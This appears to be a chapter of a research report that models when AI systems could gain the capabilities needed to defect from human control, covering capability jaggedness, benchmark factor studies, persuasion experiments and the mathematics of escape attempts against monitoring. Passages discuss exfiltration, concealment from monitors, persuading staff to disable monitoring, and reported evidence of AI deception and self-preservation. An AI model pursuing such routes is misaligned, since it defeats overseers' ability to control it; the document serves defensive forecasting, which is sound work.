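People who doubt that an AI could defect sometimes break a route into many stages, give each a moderate probability and multiply. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky names this error and gives the example of the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six things that Donald Trump needed to do to win the 2016 Republican presidential nomination, which Trump then won. Six stages at 50% each come to less than 2%, which looks like a strong result even though each 50% is only a guess.

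The trick works because people avoid extreme probabilities. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, the blogger Jeff Kaufman summarises Yudkowsky's complaint that anyone who lists enough stages can drive the answer to nearly zero, even if the reader supplies the numbers. A sceptic will be tempted to list more stages. *Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy* gives the example of a claim whose correct probability is 90%, presented as two dozen smaller claims that must all be true. The smaller claims would need to average about 99.6% to give the right answer. A reader who cautiously said 95% for each would end up at 29%.

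Multiplying probabilities is still the right way to combine necessary stages, as long as the probability of each stage assumes that the earlier ones have happened. An AI that has escaped and hidden for a month is evidently quite capable, so its chance of managing the next step is higher than it looked at the start. Jackson and colleagues make a similar point about AI risk models, most of which treat their parameters as independent with little justification. They think an AI's capabilities are likely to rise together, so one that is good at writing malicious software is probably good at avoiding detection too. The sceptic must also check that each stage is necessary. Some routes require the AI to escape, for example, but an AI that somebody releases doesn't need to.

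Sotala began his series in response to critics who objected that arguments for AI risk depend on a chain of events, each of which has to occur. He answered that there are several chains and any one of them could be enough. He is right that blocking one route doesn't make people safe if others are open. But listing many routes can make an AI's success look certain when it isn't, because the routes may depend on the same capability. If an AI had ten independent routes, each with a 20% chance of being open, the chance that at least one was open would be 89%. If instead every route needed concealment, and there was only a 20% chance that the AI was capable of it, the chance that any route was open couldn't exceed 20%, however many routes there were.

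A list of routes to success should state which capabilities each route needs and how much the routes share. Sotala gives four ways an AI could gain a decisive advantage, but says they aren't mutually exclusive. For example, a sudden abundance of computing power for AI to use could help bring about another of the four, AI designing ever faster hardware. The four ways are useful as a checklist, but they shouldn't be counted as separate chances of success.

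The two errors are the same. If an AI can succeed by any of ten routes, its overseers have to close all ten, so counting routes for the AI means multiplying stages for the overseers. The dialogue *Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy* makes this connection. One speaker argues that people will never make AI safe because they would have to solve a long list of problems, many of them on the first attempt. The other, Simplicia, asks whether he is committing the multiple stage fallacy, which he has mocked elsewhere. He is, unless he can show that the solutions would fail more or less independently.

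A list of routes can also be too short. Jackson and colleagues warn that a model covering only some of the ways things could go wrong will tend to underestimate the total risk, and that no objective test shows when a list is long enough. Cybersecurity specialists share a standard catalogue of the steps attackers take, but nothing similar exists for loss of control. Adding a route to the formula can make the onset earlier or leave it unchanged, but can never make it later. So if an overseer has the requirements of each listed route right, the onset she calculates is the latest possible one, and a route she hasn't thought of may already be open.

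## Measuring how uneven a system's capabilities are

An overseer can use a list of routes to see which abilities matter, but she still has to find out how strong a particular system is in each. In the made-up example, she could read the scores off a table. Real test results come in percentages, points or hours, so she needs a common scale before she can say that a system is better at one thing than another.

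### The jaggedness index

Morris and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, use people as the common scale. For each task they take the gap between the model's score and the human average, and divide it by the human standard deviation, which measures how far people typically fall from their own average:

z = (model's score − human average) ÷ human standard deviation

If people average 50 on a test with a standard deviation of 10, a model that scores 70 has a z of 2. Morris and colleagues then clip the results at a limit, C. With a limit of 3, a z of 40 counts as 3 and a z of −7 counts as −3. Otherwise a single task that computers do absurdly well, such as long multiplication, would swamp everything else. The jaggedness index, J, is the standard deviation of the clipped scores:

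J = √[ Σ(zᵢ − z̄)² ÷ N ]

Here zᵢ is the clipped score on task i, z̄ is the average of the clipped scores and N is the number of tasks. J can't exceed C, and it is 0 for a model that is equally far above people, or equally far below them, on every task.

Morris and colleagues give an example using two older Google models and two tests. One is AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition for strong school pupils, who average 6.24 out of 15 with a standard deviation of 3.5. The other is ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles on which people average 64.2% with a standard deviation of 22.8 points.

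| Model | Maths score | Maths z | Puzzle score | Puzzle z | Average z | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 | 1.99 | 41% | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 | 2.29 | 75% | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

The arithmetic is right. With only two tasks, J is half the distance between the two z-scores. That distance is about 3.0 for the older model and 1.8 for the newer one, so J falls by 0.6, from about 1.5 to 0.9. Morris and colleagues read this fall as a sign that Gemini became smoother, though they offer the example to illustrate the method and leave proper measurement for later.

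Comparing two tasks measures little more than the gap between them, and that gap depends partly on the tests' maximum scores and human baselines. A perfect score is 2.50 standard deviations above the human average in maths but only 1.57 in puzzles, so a model that answered every question correctly would still look uneven, with a J of 0.47. Gemini 3 Pro was so close to full marks in maths that it had little room to improve there, so the ceiling may explain some of its new smoothness. The maths baseline also comes from gifted pupils, while the puzzle baseline comes from more ordinary adults. Comparing the models with the general public on both tests would have made them look more jagged.

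More tasks and better tests would fix these problems, but the index still wouldn't measure the ability to defect. The first system in the made-up example scored 9, 4, 8 and 7 for exfiltration, concealment, persuasion and resource acquisition, which gives an average of 7 and, by the same formula, a jaggedness of 1.87. A system that scored 9, 5, 9 and 5 would also average 7 but would be slightly more jagged, at 2.00. Only this more jagged system meets the minimum of 5 on all four abilities, so it is the dangerous one of the two, although Morris and colleagues suspect that smoother systems generally pose the greater danger of loss of control.

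The result also depends on what goes into the profile. Morris and colleagues suggest listing basic cognitive abilities such as memory, practical skills such as coding, or the tasks people use AI for. None of these is a list of what a system needs to defect, although practical skills come closest. Each item can also be uneven in itself. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) divides cyber capability into knowledge of security, success at practice challenges and the ability to write attacks that work, because a model may understand a weakness without being able to exploit it. Such a model could get a high cyber score if tested only on knowledge and a low one if tested only on writing attacks.

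### When neither system is ahead

Suppose one system scores 9 for exfiltration and 4 for concealment, another scores 4 for exfiltration and 9 for concealment, and the two are equal at everything else. Which one is more capable overall depends on how much weight each ability is given. If exfiltration has a weight of 60% and concealment 40%, the first system scores 7 and the second 6. If the weights are swapped, the first scores 6 and the second 7.

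Comparing systems ability by ability gives what mathematicians call a partial order. One system ranks above another if it scores at least as high on every ability and higher on at least one. If each is ahead on something, neither ranks above the other. Morris and colleagues imagine a Model X that is very persuasive but bad at getting facts right, and a Model Y that is good at cyberattacks but easy to trick into ignoring its rules. They say the two pose different risks, and it would be odd to insist that one must be riskier overall before knowing where someone meant to use them.

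An overseer can still learn something from a partial order, without any weights. If system A ranks above system B, and B can defect, then A can too in the same circumstances, because a higher score never removes a route to defection in the formulas above. This can save her a lot of testing when a new model beats an old one at everything.

When two systems can't be ranked, averaging each one's scores hides that fact. On a route that requires at least 5 for both exfiltration and concealment, both of the systems above fail, each on a different ability. Yet with equal weights, both average 6.5, which looks like a pass. The overseer needs to know which ability is holding each system back, because a small improvement in concealment would open the route to one system but not the other.

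How often one of two systems is ahead on every ability depends on how strongly the abilities are correlated. If four abilities were unrelated, the chance of this would be 1 in 8, and with seven it would be 1 in 64. If the abilities always rose together, a single number would be enough to rank any two systems.

### How closely capabilities rise together

Researchers have studied how uneven AI capabilities are by collecting many models' scores on many benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI systems. They then use methods such as factor analysis and principal component analysis to check how much of the variation in scores a single underlying factor can explain. If one factor explained 100% of the variation between models, a model's overall level would be enough to predict its score on every test.

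The newest of these studies, Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026), used the public Artificial Analysis leaderboard as it stood on 6 July 2026. The leaderboard had complete scores on 12 benchmarks for 96 configurations, each a model at a particular setting. The average correlation between two benchmarks was 0.79, and every pair was positively correlated. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports a stronger pattern in a much smaller sample, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a slightly weaker one in a larger sample. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, describes an earlier study by Ilić and Gignac that used hundreds of models.

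| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Variation that one factor explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu | 96 configurations | 12 | 79.4% |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 | 90.0% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Ilić and Gignac (2024) | 591 | 12 | 65.6% |

These percentages come from different methods, so the differences between them don't mean much. Some studies also find more than one factor. Burnell and colleagues found three in 2023, and the largest explained only 33% of the variation the tests shared. A 2026 study of 60 models found eight. Zhu points out that the number depends on the researcher's rule for when to stop counting, as well as on the data. Even where one factor dominates, as in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, two tests can be almost uncorrelated. The correlation there between a programming test and a general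 knowledge test was 0.04, though that figure may rest on very few models.

Test results agree partly because new models beat old ones at nearly everything. Even two unrelated skills would correlate across several years of models, much as shoe size and vocabulary do among children. When Zhu removed each benchmark's trend over time, the first factor's share of common variation fell from 74.5% to 59.6% in a three-factor version of the analysis. The sample was too small to be sure of this drop, since the margin of error runs from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33. Zhu also warns that the trend contains real progress. For an overseer comparing two models from the same month, though, the lower figure is probably the better guide.

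In the test most useful here, Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and tried to predict it from the other 11. For the four benchmarks of paid work and tool use, the plain average of the others predicted about 77% of the variation. Using three factors raised this to 81%, but the gain disappeared with some prediction methods. A general index is therefore a good guide to an untested skill, but not good enough when that skill might be the bottleneck. If the four abilities in the made-up example correlated at 0.79 with one another and followed a bell curve, one system would be ahead on all four in about 62% of pairs, leaving more than a third of pairs with no ranking.

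Systems can be very uneven even when a strong common factor explains the differences between them. Suppose three models score 7, 8 and 9 for exfiltration, and 2, 3 and 4 for concealment. One factor explains all the variation between them, but each is five points worse at concealment than at exfiltration. Factor studies scale each benchmark relative to the other models, so a weakness that all the models share doesn't show up. The claim that every system becomes able to defect at the same level of general capability can still hold if systems are very uneven, provided that they are all uneven in the same way. It fails if their gaps differ, as in the earlier example of two systems with different averages.

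The studies haven't tested the abilities that matter most for defection. Zhu's benchmarks cover academic knowledge, scientific programming, finding information in long documents, following instructions, and office and computer work. The core set in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* covers mathematics, programming, general knowledge and science. Of the seven capabilities that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists as relevant to loss of control, these benchmarks relate directly only to the agentic ones. None of them tests whether a model can hide something from a monitor, persuade a person or copy itself.

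There is a little evidence about situational awareness, a related ability. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, note that scores on a well-known test of it correlate moderately with scores on a test of general knowledge. They take this as a reason to doubt that the first test measures situational awareness specifically, but it could also mean that situational awareness increases with general capability. Concealment might too, because a system that hides things well has to plan ahead and guess what its readers will notice. But it might not, because developers try to make their models worse at deceiving people while improving them at almost everything on a leaderboard.

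### Whether the gaps will close

Toner argues that unevenness will last, first because it is hard to train a system where nobody can check the answer or where an opponent interferes. She adds that some work depends on context that is hard to give a model. A programmer can hand over an entire codebase as text, but a colleague who manages the finances of Toner's research centre at Georgetown University has to deal with several clumsy computer systems, outdated instructions, and officials whose help depends on knowing them. A model that learned to do this for Georgetown might have to start again elsewhere.

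Her other reason is that much work is physical, even when it looks like desk work. Toner's husband is a chemist who builds parts for his experiments, finds that they don't quite work and builds different ones. She doubts that a system without decades of such tinkering could advise him as well as an experienced laboratory scientist could. She also thinks that, although AI can already build a relationship with one person by text, it may take much longer to manage a video call full of people who want different things. If so, an AI that needed one helper would have an easier time than one that needed a dozen to work together.

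Other people expect general learning to fill the gaps in AI capabilities. Some think companies will soon have "drop-in remote workers", systems that can do whatever a human employee can do from home. Others expect AI that does AI research to fill the gaps. Toner's clearest example of this view is a chart by Leopold Aschenbrenner that compares successive models to a preschooler, a primary school pupil and a clever teenager, then extends the line to an automated AI researcher. Morris and colleagues expect the unevenness to last, but concede that it may be temporary, because a sufficiently advanced system could teach itself any skill it lacked.

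The common factor gives this view some support. So does the jump from 41% to 75% on visual puzzles between two versions of Gemini, which shows that a large gap can close quickly. But the argument from automated research depends on the researchers, human or AI, being able to tell when a skill has improved. In areas like business strategy, where nobody can check the answer, an AI researcher would be stuck too. The point about a system that can teach itself anything is true almost by definition, but it doesn't help an overseer watching systems that can't do so yet.

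Neither side's arguments show which ability will come last. Exfiltration looks like something a system could learn early, because it is easy to check whether a copy runs. Concealment looks harder because developers are trying to detect it. But they might train concealment by accident. If they penalise whatever their monitor catches, the system gets quick, reliable feedback about what the monitor misses, so concealment also becomes easy to check.

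### What developers' own thresholds show

AI companies set capability thresholds for deciding when a model needs stronger safeguards, and the dates when models reach them roughly show when each capability arrived. OpenAI first treated a model as "High" in biology in July 2025, and first treated one as "High" in cybersecurity about seven months later, in February 2026. In September 2026, after about another seven months, it named GPT-6 Astra its first model at "Critical", the next level up, in cybersecurity.

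Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, also from September 2026, describes similar unevenness within one model. Anthropic judged that the model had reached the CB-1 threshold, which concerns help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2, which concerns new and worse kinds. It also judged that the model had not caused a sustained doubling of the speed of AI research.

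OpenAI made both "High" designations as a precaution, when it couldn't rule out that a model had reached the level. These dates therefore show when the company stopped being confident that a model was below the threshold, which may be well before the model crossed it. A more cautious company would have made the same designations sooner. It is also unknown whether "High" is as hard to reach in biology as in cybersecurity. If it is easier in biology, a system equally capable in both fields would still have reached it there first.

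The thresholds also mostly concern what a malicious person could do with a model's help. Cyber and research skills could directly help an AI defect, but biology skills would matter only for some routes to defection. None of the designations covers concealment or persuasion, so a system could reach "Critical" in cyber while its overseers knew very little about the weaker ability that was preventing it from defecting successfully.

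### Persuasion

Persuasion is one ability that has been measured well. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the results with those of a control group who chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

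The study was set up to help the human persuaders perform well. Some had won their places in a tournament with 1,154 entrants. The 56 elite debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics themselves and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The best could win £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Shift they produced, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
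| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Forty-three of the debaters were coached by practising against the AI that had beaten them and looking at what it would have said in their place, but this didn't help them significantly. Across the first two experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues made 318 estimates of individual people's persuasiveness, and none was higher than the AI's average. Among participants who began by opposing a proposal, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a person, depending on which group that person came from.

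In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. An AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person over the control group. Canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the same charity raised them by 6.6 pence.

The AI's lead seems to come mostly from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The slowed AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37. The number of claims predicted persuasion very well for both people and AIs, whether or not the claims were true. A developer could therefore make a system less persuasive without changing the model, by limiting how much it can write to any one employee. A persuasion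 score measures what a system can do under particular conditions.

When the researchers followed up with 2,782 participants five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. The effect on donations had disappeared.

These results show a system well above expert human level at one kind of persuasion, and the models in the study are no longer the newest. But the made-up example defined persuasion as getting people to do what they would otherwise refuse to do, and moving a stranger 13 points on a policy question falls short of that. The participants were paid volunteers with little at stake. If an AI asked an engineer to switch off its monitoring, the engineer would have a job to lose and, ideally, some training in what to expect. However, the AI in the experiments had one conversation of about 14 minutes,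 while a defecting AI might have months and might need to win over only one person out of thousands.

### The evidence for eight properties

Uuk and colleagues assessed the evidence for the whole range of relevant abilities. They listed eight properties from published accounts of how people might lose control of AI, and picked 19 studies that had tested at least one of them. Three of the reviewers then rated every study on whether it measured what it claimed to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its results would hold outside the laboratory. Each rating was "reasonable", "caution" or "insufficient". A study with any "insufficient" rating counted as "speculative", and the others counted as weak or strong evidence for or against the property.

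The review rated six of the eight properties "weakly plausible": agency, goal misgeneralisation (learning a goal that only matched the intended one during training), persuasion, reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a system is scored), self-preservation and strategic deception. Strategic deception had the most assessments, and six of the seven found some evidence for it. Autonomous replication was rated "speculative" because one study found evidence for it and the other found evidence against it. Situational awareness was rated "weakly implausible" because three assessments found evidence against it, including the strongest assessment in the review.

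Uuk and colleagues stress that "plausible" describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. The ratings don't measure ability either. Persuasion and strategic deception have the same rating, but a system could be very good at one and very bad at the other. Several of the properties, such as reward hacking and self-preservation, are also as much about what a system tends to do as about what it can do. The ratings therefore show where the research is thin and can't serve as a capability profile.

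The scores also depend on judgement. The three raters agreed completely on 60% of them, mostly by choosing "caution", and a standard measure of agreement beyond chance was only 0.24. A measure better suited to such lopsided ratings gave 0.67. Uuk and colleagues also worked out what stricter and more generous raters would have concluded, and the conclusions about situational awareness ranged from "highly implausible" to "weakly plausible". This uncertainty matters because a system that can't detect when people are testing it would have difficulty behaving well only during tests.

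The review covers models released up to the middle of 2025, which Uuk and colleagues say were already a generation behind when they wrote. Its judgment on persuasion, for instance, is based on two studies from 2024 and 2025 and does not consider Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. A rating of "implausible" from that period therefore offers little reassurance about a model from late 2026.

Even with up-to-date ratings, an overseer couldn't combine them into an overall rating. Uuk and colleagues assess each property separately and don't rate their combined effect, because "no validated model specifies how they combine". The accounts they drew on treat the properties as necessary for loss of control, but nobody has shown that all eight together would be enough. The properties may also depend on one another. For example, a system may need situational awareness before it can deliberately do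 badly on a test of its abilities, so a mistake about its situational awareness could also make the evidence on deliberate underperformance misleading.

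## Calculating when the requirements are met together

If an overseer assumes a formula for combining a system's abilities, such as the three routes in the running example, she can calculate when the system becomes able to defect, how suddenly this happens, and which of her assumptions the answer depends on. She can't use arithmetic to establish which formula is correct.

### One crossing on each path

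The simplest case is a system that either has an ability or lacks it. In the running example, exfiltration arrives at time 2, persuasion at 4, resource acquisition at 6 and concealment at 9, so the onset is time 6, when the first route opens. Blocking sets give the same answer from the other side. A blocking set stops protecting the overseer as soon as the system gains any ability in it, and she is safe while at least one blocking set holds:

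time of onset = the largest, over all blocking sets, of the earliest arrival time within each set

Five pairs of abilities block all three routes. The two pairs that include exfiltration stop blocking them at time 2, and the pairs that join persuasion to resource acquisition or to concealment stop at time 4. The pair of resource acquisition and concealment blocks them until time 6, so the onset is again 6. Reliability theory uses the same arithmetic to calculate when machines break down. In *Distortion Representations of Multivariate Distributions* (2020), a machine fails as soon as every component in any one of its minimal cut sets has failed.

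Now suppose that the system's abilities never decline and the levels it needs never change. Any route to defection that opens then stays open, so each system that ever becomes able to defect has exactly one threshold on its own path. A similar rule holds for chances of success. *Fuzzy Fault Trees* (2025) proves that in any combination of "and" and "or" gates with independent components, making one component more probable never makes the whole less probable.

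Systems can become able to defect at different average levels of ability, even when the requirements are the same. If a route to defection needs a score of at least 5 out of 10 on each of two abilities, the systems that can defect fill one corner of a square plot of the two scores, and the boundary of that corner is L-shaped. If the route needs at least 5 on each of four abilities, a system that improves evenly becomes able to defect at an average of 5. A system that already scores 10 on three of them becomes able to defect when the fourth reaches 5, at an average of 8.75.

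With the three routes, a system can become able to defect at an average of only 2.5, by scoring 5 for persuasion and concealment and 0 for the other two capabilities. Another system could score 10 for exfiltration and persuasion and just under 5 for the other two, and be unable to defect at an average of almost 7.5. The extra routes lower the averages at which systems become able to defect, but also widen the range of those averages from 3.75 points to 5.

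### Crossing more than once

The assumption that requirements stay fixed fails when the defences change. Suppose that defection needs all four abilities, and the system becomes able to defect at time 9, when its concealment reaches the required level of 5. At time 10 the developer installs a better monitor, which raises the required level to 6, and the system reaches 6 at time 12. The system can therefore defect between times 9 and 10, can't between 10 and 12, and can again from time 12. An overseer who tests it at time 11 would be right that it can't defect, but wrong to infer that it never could. The new monitor also wouldn't stop a copy of the system that escaped at time 9.

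Systems can also lose abilities. In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) trained small image generators on pictures of coloured circles and triangles. When they trained one further on combinations it kept getting wrong, the new examples overwrote what it had learned about colour and shape. These were toy models, so the result shows only that forgetting can happen. But a developer who retrains a model for an unrelated purpose might unknowingly close a route to defection, and might reopen it in the next round of training.

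Permissions are a different difficulty because one model can be in several deployments at once. If it can send messages to outside computers in one deployment but not in another, the two have different crossing times. A customer could take the model across the boundary in an afternoon by moving it to the deployment that allows outside messages, without changing its abilities. An overseer who cares about every deployment has to use the earliest crossing time among them, which is equivalent to joining the deployments with "or".

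The formula also assumes that a system with all the required abilities can combine them. *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning* (Rydel, 2026) analyzes a simplified kind of neural network mathematically and finds that it can learn two facts without being able to combine them, until a single linking fact suddenly makes many new inferences possible. If something similar happens with the abilities needed for defection, each route also requires a link between its abilities. If several routes lack the same link, they could all become available at once when a system acquires it.

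### When abilities work some of the time

Most abilities come in degrees, and a system that conceals its actions in 60% of attempts neither has concealment nor lacks it. A common way to describe such an ability is a logistic curve, which gives the chance of success, p, for a system at level x:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(x − m))

Here m is the midpoint, the level at which the ability works half the time. The odds of success, p ÷ (1 − p), equal e^(x − m). The curve has a scale of 1, meaning that raising the level by one unit multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.72. Going from a 10% chance (odds of 1 to 9) to a 90% chance (odds of 9 to 1) multiplies the odds by 81. The width of onset for a single ability is therefore the natural logarithm of 81, or about 4.39.

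If a route needs four abilities that succeed or fail independently, each with a midpoint of 0, the route works with probability p⁴, where p is the chance that each ability works. For the route to work 10% of the time, each ability has to work 56.2% of the time, which happens at level 0.25. For the route to work 90% of the time, each has to work 97.4% of the time, which happens at level 3.62. The width is the difference between these levels, 3.37. The route's midpoint is 1.66, where each ability works 84.1% of the time.

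If any one of the four abilities is enough, defection fails only when all four fail. The chance of failure is then the mirror image of the chance of success when all four are required, so the width is again 3.37 but the midpoint is −1.66. Compared with relying on a single ability, requiring all of several aligned abilities delays the onset and requiring any one of them brings it forward, but both make it about a quarter sharper.

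| Abilities joined by "and" | Midpoint | Width |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4.39 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 3.69 |
| 4 | 1.66 | 3.37 |
| 10 | 2.63 | 3.20 |
| 100 | 4.97 | 3.10 |

The width can't fall much further. When a route needs a very large number of abilities, n, each has to be nearly certain to work. If each has a small chance q of failing, the route's chance of working is about e^(−nq). This is 10% when nq is 2.303 and 90% when nq is 0.105, so q has to fall by a factor of 21.9 however many abilities there are. The limit on the width is the natural logarithm of 21.9, which is 3.08. A long list of aligned requirements can therefore make the onset at most about 30% sharper than a single ability's.

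The midpoint has no such limit, because each doubling of the list delays it further, by 0.88 at first and by about 0.69 once the list is long. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) predicts a similar pattern by a different method. A model that is reasonably good at single skills would need to be scaled up tenfold to be as good at pairs of skills, and tenfold again for sets of four.

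Mixing "and" with "or" can sharpen the onset more than either does alone. In the running example, any three of the four abilities complete at least one route, and so does the pair of persuasion and concealment. If each ability works with the same chance p, then:

chance of success = p⁴ + 4p³(1 − p) + p²(1 − p)²

The midpoint of this curve is 0.32 and its width is 2.69, nearly 40% less than a single ability's. It is narrower because luck matters less when one success can't complete a route and one failure can't close every route. *The Shape of Node Reliability* (Brown and Mol, 2017) describes an old theorem that such curves are S-shaped under weak conditions. This means the whole is less reliable than its parts when the parts work poorly, and more reliable when they work well. In the example, the whole becomes more reliable than its parts once each ability works more than 71% of the time.

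No mixture, on the other hand, can make the onset wider than 4.39. Call an ability decisive if, given how the others turn out, the result depends on it. Then:

slope of the whole's chance = sum over abilities of (slope of the ability's chance × chance that it is decisive)

Duminil-Copin (2018), in *Sharp threshold phenomena in statistical physics*, proves this formula for components with equal chances, and *Lectures on noise sensitivity and percolation* (2011) proves it with a separate chance for each. On a logistic curve of scale 1, the slope of an ability's chance is p(1 − p). If f is the whole's chance of success, a standard inequality for independent events gives:

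f(1 − f) ≤ sum over abilities of (p(1 − p) × chance that it is decisive)

The right-hand side is the slope of f, so f is always at least as steep as a single logistic curve at the same height. Therefore, f must rise from 10% to 90% within 4.39 units. Duminil-Copin proves a stronger inequality for equal chances, but this one also holds for unequal chances, so the 4.39-unit limit applies to jagged profiles too.

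Much of this depends on the four abilities being independent. If they always succeeded or failed together, "and", "or" and a single ability would all give the same curve, with no sharpening. It also depends on the shape of the curve. In a toy model by Okawa and colleagues, a system has a fixed chance of learning each ability at every step and never forgets one. If p is now that chance, the probability that the system has learned all n abilities by step t is (1 − (1 − p)^t)^n. They describe the resulting curves as much sharper for larger n.

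Requiring several abilities together sharpens the onset only on some axes. If the steps are short and we measure time in multiples of the average time it takes to learn one ability, a single ability goes from 10% to 90% in 2.20 units, while a set of four takes 2.82, so the onset is wider. But it is narrower in proportion, because the 90% point comes 21.9 times as late as the 10% point for one ability and only 4.4 times as late for four. Whether the onset looks sharper can therefore depend on whether the horizontal axis is logarithmic.

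### What a jagged profile changes

The calculations for four abilities used the same midpoint for all of them, which is the opposite of a jagged profile. Suppose instead that the midpoints are 0, 2, 4 and 8, and everything else stays the same.

| Requirement | Level at 10% | Level at 50% | Level at 90% | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ability, midpoint 0 | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 | 4.39 |
| All of four, aligned | 0.25 | 1.66 | 3.62 | 3.37 |
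| Any of four, aligned | −3.62 | −1.66 | −0.25 | 3.37 |
| All of four, jagged | 5.97 | 8.04 | 10.22 | 4.25 |
| Any of four, jagged | −2.35 | −0.25 | 1.54 | 3.89 |

When the jagged system needs all four abilities, it follows the slowest one almost exactly. Its midpoint is 8.04, compared with 8 for that ability alone, and unevenness removes about 86% of the sharpening. When any one ability is enough, unevenness removes only about half of the sharpening. The loss is smaller because the first ability is only 2 units ahead of the next, whereas the last is 4 units behind its nearest neighbour. Sharpness depends on how many abilities arrive near the one that determines the onset.

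Unevenness also lengthens the interval in which some parts of the plan are likely to work but the whole plan is likely to fail. At level −0.25, the jagged system has an even chance that at least one of its four abilities works, but it doesn't have an even chance that all four work until level 8.04. That gap is 8.29 units, compared with 3.33 for the aligned system. At level 6, the jagged system's abilities work 99.8%, 98.2%, 88.1% and 11.9% of the time. Their average is 74%, but the whole plan works only 10% of the time. An aligned system whose plan also worked 10% of the time would have an average of 57%.

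This gives an overseer more warning if she knows which ability is last and tests it. If she doesn't, she can learn little from an average of 74%. She could mistake the system for one that succeeds most of the time, or get used to high scores that never seem to lead to anything and stop paying attention before the last ability improves.

Experiments by Okawa and colleagues show such a bottleneck on a small scale. The researchers trained an image generator on examples of each feature of a small blue triangle, but never on the full combination, and then asked it to produce one. The generator had learned rough shapes and sizes by its fourth pass through the training data, but it didn't learn to make the triangle blue until about the fortieth, because most of the pictures it had seen were red. The researchers multiplied the scores for shape, size and colour, and this product rose sharply when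 the generator learned the colour. The sum of the three scores had been rising smoothly all along, which the researchers call deceptive.

### Forecasting the first and last arrivals

A forecaster doesn't know when each ability will reach the required level. Suppose she expects all four to do so on the same date, but each forecast has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 12 months. The expected gap between the first arrival and the last is then 2.06 standard deviations, or about 25 months.

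The errors probably aren't independent, since a breakthrough or a shortage of chips would affect all four abilities. If their correlation is 0.8, we can split each error into a part that all four share and a part of its own. The shared part moves every date by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the gap. The separate part has a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.8), or about 0.447, times the original. The expected gap shrinks by the same factor, to 0.92 times the original standard deviation, or about 11 months.

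Correlation also makes it harder to predict when the last ability will arrive. With independent errors, the standard deviation of that date is 8.4 months, because the latest of four dates varies less than any one of them. With a correlation of 0.8, it is 11.4 months. When errors are highly correlated, an overseer therefore gets less warning between the first ability and the last, and is less certain at the start about when the last will arrive.

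Zhu's average correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks describes how different models' scores vary together, so we can infer little from it about how a forecaster's errors vary together. If the forecaster also expects the abilities to arrive on different dates, as with a jagged profile, the gap will usually be longer than either calculation gives.

### Repeated attempts

A system that can try again needs only one attempt to work, so repeated attempts act like an "or":

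chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt succeeds 1% of the time, 100 independent attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success. On the logistic scale, making 100 attempts lowers the midpoint by almost 5 units, to the level where a single attempt succeeds 0.7% of the time, even though the system has not improved.

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. Suppose the overseer's 1% is an average over two possibilities she considers equally likely. Either the defences have a flaw and each attempt works 2% of the time, or they don't and no attempt works. Then 100 attempts give only a 43% chance of success. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) makes this point about repeated security checks, where using the average overstates how much the checks will find. Using the average for defection would make the system look more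 dangerous than it is.

The error grows with the number of attempts. At a constant success rate of 1% per attempt, about every 69 further attempts halve the chance that the system has failed every time. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains that results averaged over many problems often improve much more slowly because a few problems have success rates close to zero. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) states that in such cases, if the chance of failing every time falls with the number of attempts n as n^(−α), halving it requires multiplying n by 2^(1/α). When α is 0.5, each halving requires quadrupling n.

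Detection usually does more to limit repeated attempts. A student who fails an exam can sit it again, but an AI that its overseers catch trying to escape may never get another chance. Suppose that overseers notice a failed attempt with a chance of d and then shut the system down for good. Each attempt ends in success, in a failure they notice, or in a failure they miss, after which the system can try again. With no limit on the number of attempts, this gives:

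chance of ever succeeding = p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × d)

Monitoring doesn't have to be very good to take away most of the benefit of trying repeatedly. If p is 1% and the overseers never notice a failure, the system is certain to succeed eventually. If they notice one failure in ten, its chance of ever succeeding falls to about 9%. If they notice only one in a hundred, the chance is about 50%.

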